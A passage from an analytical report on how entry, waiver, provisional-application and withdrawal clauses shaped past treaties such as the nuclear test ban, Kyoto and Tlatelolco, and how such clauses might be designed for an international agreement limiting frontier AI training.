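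The treaty only partly explains the halt in testing. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, years before the treaty opened for signature in 1996. By then the main nuclear powers had tested enough to rely on computer models and laboratory work, and a new test would have been politically damaging. The negotiations did help, since France and China hurried to finish their final tests before the text was ready. States that sign a treaty also have a duty, explained earlier, not to defeat its purpose before ratifying it.

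Because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, inspectors cannot use it to visit the site of a suspicious explosion. American officials suspect China of testing in secret by setting off small devices in large underground spaces, which muffle the shock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment to learn how to detect such tests from far away. China denies testing, and an on-site inspection might settle the dispute.

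The commission also depends on governments to fund a treaty that doesn't bind them. Those governments approved no increase in its budget for 2026 and 2027, even to cover inflation, while many of its monitoring stations are ageing. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that money problems now threaten the monitoring.

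States can also leave easily. Russia told the UN in November 2023 that it was withdrawing its ratification of the test-ban treaty but would remain a signatory and keep working in the commission, according to the United Nations' *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2023). Kommersant describes this as matching the United States, which had announced during Trump's first term that it would not seek to ratify. In late 2025 both countries threatened to resume testing. Russia's envoy to the nuclear agency in Vienna admitted in November 2026 that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out new tests, according to Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026).

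The nuclear test ban is partly encouraging for AI, because governments paid for shared monitoring and mostly kept to the ban without being legally bound. But the leading powers had already given up testing, and sensors can detect a test from thousands of kilometres away. The leading powers have not yet given up frontier AI training, and it cannot yet be detected in that way.

### How much the rules themselves did

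Negotiators know roughly who will ratify when they choose a threshold. The treaty banning nuclear weapons could not make its entry into force depend on any nuclear power because none joined the negotiations. Governments agreed on 55% for Paris after China and the United States had jointly announced their climate plans in 2014. Some governments may have demanded a strict rule for the test ban because they were not eager to be bound. When a treaty with a low threshold takes effect sooner than one with a high threshold, the reason may therefore be that its members were more willing from the start.

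The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement come closest to a fair comparison, because both required at least 55 parties and 55% of emissions to enter into force. Kyoto took 7.2 years to do so and Paris took less than one. Part of the gap arose because Kyoto's 55% counted only industrialised countries' emissions, which gave Russia a veto. Most of it probably arose because Kyoto set legal limits on emissions, which the American government refused, while Paris let every country choose its own target.

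A safer way to estimate the threshold's effect is to change the rule and assume that the same states ratified on the same dates. If Kyoto had required only 55 ratifications, with no emissions threshold, it would have entered into force in August 2002, two and a half years earlier than it did. By then, states with about 37% of industrialised emissions had ratified, including the EU and Japan. Earlier entry into force would have given them some time to prepare but little else, because the first targets applied only from 2008.

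The same exercise gives larger differences for the test ban. The Acronym Institute records the entry threshold each camp proposed, and the actual ratifications show what would have happened under each one.

| Entry rule for the test ban | Who wanted it | In force in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 65 states | India, Australia and others | Yes, since about 2001 |
| 40 states plus the five declared nuclear powers | United States | No, the United States and China have not ratified |
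| The eight states able to test | Britain | No, six of the eight are missing |
| The 37 host countries, or 75 states after five years | Ramaker | Probably, since 2002 |
| 44 listed states | Ramaker's final text, to satisfy Britain, China and Russia | No |

India refused to sign partly because the treaty could not take effect without its signature. India preferred a rule requiring only a set number of countries, which would have let it stay out without blocking the others.

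The exercise assumes that governments would have ratified in the same order under any rule, but some would not have. Russia and China might have refused to sign a treaty that could bind them while India stayed free to test. Britain and France might have waited longer. Even if the order had stayed the same, a test ban in force since 2001 would have allowed inspections in Russia, Britain, France and about 170 countries without nuclear weapons, but not in China, where American officials now suspect secret tests.

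## Entry and exit rules compared for an AI agreement

Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to choose among the four kinds of entry rule described above, or combine them. Several AI texts already contain an entry rule, and most use a plain count.

### What the existing texts require

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. According to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024), the convention takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them member states. The European Union can ratify as a single party, counting towards the five but not the three. Governments that join agree to keep AI consistent with human rights. The convention leaves out national defence and sets no limit on training,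 so it can work without any particular country. Even so, it had fewer than five ratifications a year after it opened. The Council's online treaty register lists any later ratifications.

Two private drafts would limit AI development itself. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. It would take effect 60 days after any two states ratified it, and would bind each later state 30 days after it joined. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers and prisoners of war, also needed only two ratifications, which came from Switzerland and Yugoslavia. A low number suited them because any two countries that might fight each other gained something from the promise. Two countries that promise not to train large models achieve very little unless they are the ones able to train them. The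 other draft, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, also from 2023, would need fifty states to take effect.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has final articles on amendment, withdrawal and duration, but none on entry into force. Some of its deadlines run from that date, such as the 120 days each party has to gather its large groups of chips into declared facilities. Under the Vienna Convention's default, a treaty without an entry clause needs the consent of every state that negotiated it. If the United States and China negotiated the treaty alone, it would need two ratifications. If they included eight other governments in the negotiations, each of the eight would gain a veto by default.

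The entry rule of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is harder to establish. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) gives the organisation's aims and its seat in Shanghai, but not the number of states that must ratify. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that signing made the 29 countries founding members. This could mean that signature alone binds them, which international law allows if the agreement provides for it, or the wording could be loose. The agreement stayed open after the first signing, since Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

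Some web pages describe a worldwide AI treaty already in force that appears to be invented. *The 2026 UN Global Artificial Intelligence Treaty* (2026) claims that the treaty passed fifty ratifications by 13 March 2026. On the same website, Technology & Policy Insights' *Global AI Safety Treaty Ratification* (2026) gives the treaty another name and claims 68 ratifications by 9 March, including those of the United States and India. Neither claim fits the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that July, where governments were still only holding discussions.

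### One roster, five rules

To compare entry rules, suppose that under each rule the same countries consider joining a treaty that limits AI training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power and China has 10%. The split of the other 18% is hypothetical. Three supplier states, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, together have 5%, of which the Netherlands has 1%. A country with a small but ambitious AI industry, called the latecomer, has 1%. The UN's other 187 members share 12%. Taiwan is left out because it would need a side agreement like its nuclear one.

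The five rules are:

- any two states, as in Miotti's draft;
- any fifty states;
- five named states, namely the United States, China and the three suppliers;
- any twenty states that together have 75% of computing power;
- the same five named states, except that after a set date each state that has ratified may waive the missing ones and let the treaty bind it anyway.

The table assumes that one country refuses to ratify and every other country does. A percentage means the treaty takes effect, and shows the share of computing power that members hold on its first day.

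| Entry rule | United States refuses | China refuses | Netherlands refuses | Latecomer refuses | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two | 28% | 90% | 99% | 99% | Nobody |
| Any fifty | 28% | 90% | 99% | 99% | Nobody |
| Five named | Not in force | Not in force | Not in force | 99% | Each of the five |
| Twenty states with 75% | Not in force | 90% | 99% | 99% | The United States |
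| Five named, with waiver | Up to 28% | Up to 90% | Up to 99% | 99% | Nobody, but each state can refuse to waive |

The two plain counts look best only because the comparison assumes that everyone else ratifies. If China refused, the United States would probably stay out too. Under either count, the treaty would still take effect with only 18% of computing power inside it, much as the treaty banning nuclear weapons took effect without the nuclear-armed states.

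A rule that only counts ratifications also makes it risky for a leading AI country to go first. If the United States ratified Miotti's treaty and Monaco followed, the treaty would bind the United States while China remained free to train any model. The two leading countries could avoid this by completing their domestic procedures and depositing their ratifications together, as the superpowers did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But they would then be relying on their own arrangement rather than on the entry clause.

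The share rule is worst at securing China's participation. Under the earlier formula for blocking shares, the United States, with 72%, has a veto whenever the required share s is above 28%, but China has one only if s is above 90%. If negotiators set s at 92% so that the treaty could not take effect without China, any group of smaller countries with more than 8% between them could also block it. It would be simpler to require ratification by the United States and China by name, along with a minimum number of ratifications overall.

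Computing power is also harder to measure than emissions. An American company's chips in Malaysia could count toward either country's total, and estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China differ by more than a million. The Kyoto and Montreal treaties avoided arguments by using figures from a fixed past year. But the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year, so figures two years old would cover a stock about one-eleventh the size of today's.

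Suppliers have too little computing power to matter under the share rule, but the named list gives them too much influence. Under that list, a Dutch refusal would keep a treaty covering 99% of computing power from starting. The refusal would take years to become dangerous, because somebody would have to build a factory around ASML's machines before an outsider could get chips from them. A South Korean refusal would matter sooner, since memory chips can go straight into a data centre. Suppliers can also help without joining. For example, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019 without a treaty.

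Under all five rules, the treaty starts without the latecomer. It covers 99% on the first day, and coverage shrinks as the latecomer buys chips. An entry rule applies only once, so it cannot address a country that becomes dangerous later. Adding every plausible latecomer to the named list would be a poor fix, because each would gain a veto, as the 44 listed states did in the test ban.

### How long to wait for a missing state

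A waiver needs a date, and the invented example of five states from the first section gives a rough way to choose one. Without a treaty those states carry a 9.7% risk of catastrophe over five years, and a treaty between the two leaders cuts it to 2.0%. If the risk is spread evenly over time, each month of delay costs about m = 0.13 percentage points. Holding the treaty back for T months to win a missing signature is worthwhile only if

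T < qΔ / m,

where Δ is the risk that the signature removes and q is how much waiting raises the chance of getting it.

For one of the small states, Δ is half a percentage point. The leaders should then wait no more than about four months, even if the state would certainly join after the wait and never join otherwise. For a state that will reach the leaders' level, Δ is 3.7 points and the limit under the same assumptions is about 29 months, or 14 if waiting raises the chance of joining by only 50 percentage points. These limits don't account for the possibility that the missing state uses the delay to catch up.

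Latin America's treaty against nuclear weapons, signed at Tlatelolco in Mexico City in 1967, has a waiver of this kind. By default, the treaty would take effect only once every state in the region had ratified it and several outside powers had accepted its protocols, but each ratifying state could waive those conditions for itself. Eleven had done so by April 1969, and the treaty began to operate among them. Brazil and Chile ratified without waiving the conditions, so the treaty did not bind them, and Argentina did not ratify. Brazil and Argentina both later ran unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. All three countries came fully under the treaty in 1994, after Brazil and Argentina had returned to civilian rule and begun inspecting each other's nuclear plants.

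The waiver gave the willing states a treaty 25 years before the neighbours that worried them most accepted it, but it did not noticeably speed up those neighbours' acceptance. A waiver weakens the pressure on a holdout, which knows that the others can go ahead without it. This loss of pressure matters little if the holdout's refusal would not have stopped the others anyway, but it matters a great deal for the United States and China. Neither is likely to waive the requirement that the other join, so a list of required members that allows waivers would in practice still require both.

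### Starting before ratification

States can also apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Unless the states agree otherwise, a state can end its provisional application of the treaty by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

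Countries have used provisional application for different purposes. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, then the main set of rules for world trade, operated provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, and it never entered into force. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a nerve gas attack near Damascus, it agreed to apply the convention at once instead of waiting the usual 30 days.

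Provisional obligations can be expensive to break. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, and applied it provisionally from 1994 until 2009 without ever ratifying it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion, ruling that the treaty had bound it during those years. Russia fought the award in the Dutch courts for more than a decade.

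Parties to an AI treaty could provisionally apply the steps that take time but concede little. Under MIRI's draft, parties have 120 days after entry into force to declare their large groups of chips. If ratification took 20 months, about as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed, the register of chips would be ready two years after signature. If the parties provisionally applied that article from signature, it would be ready in four months. Inspectors could also learn each other's methods while ratification was pending.

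Limits on training are harder to apply in this way. An American president can collect information and control exports under existing law, but would probably need authority from Congress to stop a company from training a model at home. If governments did manage to apply these limits, the cost of delay in the formula above would fall almost to zero, and the leaders could wait much longer for a missing state. The missing state would also have less reason to join quickly, because it would already benefit from the others' restraint. A provisional limit that ends on a fixed date would keep some of the pressure on it to join.

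### Leaving

A state that leaves an AI treaty becomes a holdout, and usually a more capable one than a country that never joined, because it already has chips and trained staff. Drafters mostly deal with this by requiring notice before a state leaves. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. In those cases, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

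Arms-control treaties usually let a country leave when it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. All three AI proposals in the table follow that model. The table's last column uses the range given earlier, six to eighteen months, for an outsider that starts a data centre and races to a training run at the treaty's limit. The figures are for a member that detects the project on the first day and gives notice of withdrawal at once.

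| Proposal | Notice | Other duties of the leaver | When the member is free again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finke | 4 months | None stated | 2 to 14 months before the outsider finishes |
| Miotti | 6 months | A statement of the extraordinary events | 0 to 12 months before |
| MIRI's draft | 12 months | Hand over or disable large groups of chips | Between 6 months after and 6 months before |

Finke bases the four-month notice period on this threat. He assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's build-up, so the notice period should be no longer than the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Better monitoring would make a longer period safe, and faster construction would call for a shorter one. Four months is already fairly short, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements studied by the political scientists Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau.

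Finke would drop the exit clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, because a state would then have little honest reason to leave. He points to the quarrels over North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and America's departure in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences. But a government that cannot leave lawfully may refuse to join or may break the rules. Dropping the clause would also weaken the protection of sovereignty, which Finke ranks second only to measuring the risk accurately.

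A longer notice period need not leave one member bound much longer than another. If China gave notice and the United States did the same the next day, both would be free of the treaty within a day of each other, whether the period was four months or twelve. A longer period would also give them more time to settle their dispute. But each extra month restricts only the members, not a country that never joined.

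MIRI's researchers chose a one-year notice period mainly to give a departing country time to give up its equipment. A country that had done so would need months to rebuild, and longer to replace the chips under an embargo. However, the United States or China would keep its seat on the Executive Council during its notice year, and because the Council acts by consensus, it could reject every plan for handing over its chips. It would then have to disable them, but if it refused, it could block a finding that it had broken the treaty.

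The researchers also mention stronger devices that their draft leaves out: switches that would let each leader shut down the other's data centres, chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence, and data centres on the soil of third countries. These would penalise leaving and would not rely on the leaver's good faith. Robust chip locks do not exist yet, and the researchers accept an estimate that developing them would take two to five years.

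Notice clauses also need careful wording. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before the three months ran out. When it left in 2003, it claimed it had only that one day left to serve. An AI treaty should require a state that suspends its notice to serve the full period again if it later decides to leave. The nuclear weapons ban keeps a departing state bound for as long as it is fighting a war, although it is hard to see how this could be enforced.

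Members do not always have to wait before suspending or leaving a treaty. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention covers treaties in which one party's serious breach "radically changes the position of every party", as it would under a cap on dangerous training. Any other party may then suspend the treaty for itself. Article 62 allows exit after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw, and Finke thinks an outsider with a real chance of overtaking the members might qualify. That argument would be weak if the drafters had discussed the possibility, as they surely would, so it is safer for the treaty to list this case as a ground for exit.

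### When too few members remain

Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a multilateral treaty that needed fifty ratifications to enter into force continues even if its membership later falls below fifty, unless the text says otherwise. A country could therefore join because the threshold assured it that many others would be bound too, and later find that most of them had left.

The Genocide Convention of 1948 needed 20 ratifications to take effect, and under Article XV it would cease to be in force if withdrawals left fewer than 16 parties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was much stricter. If any member gave notice, the treaty would end for all five two years later. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

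Such a clause keeps the entry threshold in force after the treaty starts. In the earlier example of ten identical states with a threshold of seven, each of the seven members gains 3.5. If one leaves and the treaty continues, the leaver gets 6 and the remaining six get 2.5 each, so others are tempted to leave too, until only four members remain. If the treaty instead ends when membership falls below seven, the first state to leave gets nothing, so it does better by staying and keeping its 3.5.

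That reasoning has the same weakness as the threshold itself, because the remaining six countries could sign a new treaty. With a margin of four, like the Genocide Convention's, the first four countries to leave would not end the treaty.

An AI treaty that lapsed entirely if one leader left would also be dangerous. A government that wanted to race could release every member from its obligations by leaving, and the inspections, chip registers and export controls on other countries would end too. A better clause would apply only when an essential state left, and only to the parts of the treaty that depend on that state. If either leader left, the other members could suspend the cap on training the same day, while the chip register and export controls continued.

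A fixed term reopens the entry problem when it expires. Finke proposes a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when AI development can safely resume. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions for resuming by then, they may extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Any party could then block the extension, including countries that had no veto at the start. He suggests naming a smaller group of states whose agreement is enough. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a 25-year term and left its extension to a majority of the parties, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

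### Adding a new frontier state

The states that need to be in a treaty can change within ten years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. That let France and China join later with their weapons, but India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons. An AI treaty that gave only the frontier states of 2026 a say in its rules would create a similar grievance.

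Under the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the outgoing board reserves seats on the next board for the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" at the time. An AI treaty could do the same, using a published measure of how advanced each country is in AI. A country that scored high enough would receive a council seat as soon as it ratified, without a vote.

Existing texts differ in how freely countries can join. Miotti's draft is open to every state, but MIRI's lets the council choose its own new members. Under the Council of Europe's convention, a country that is outside the organisation and did not help write the convention can be invited only if every party consents. Bargaining over entry terms can also be very slow. Russia took nineteen years to join the World Trade Organization.

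Each automatic seat adds a veto on a council that decides by consensus, so a council that expects to grow needs some form of majority voting. The measure used to award seats matters even more. If a country earned its seat by training a model above the treaty's limit, members could qualify only by breaking the rules, and only an outsider that had defied the treaty would be rewarded. A measure such as the number of declared and inspected chips would avoid this because members could qualify lawfully.
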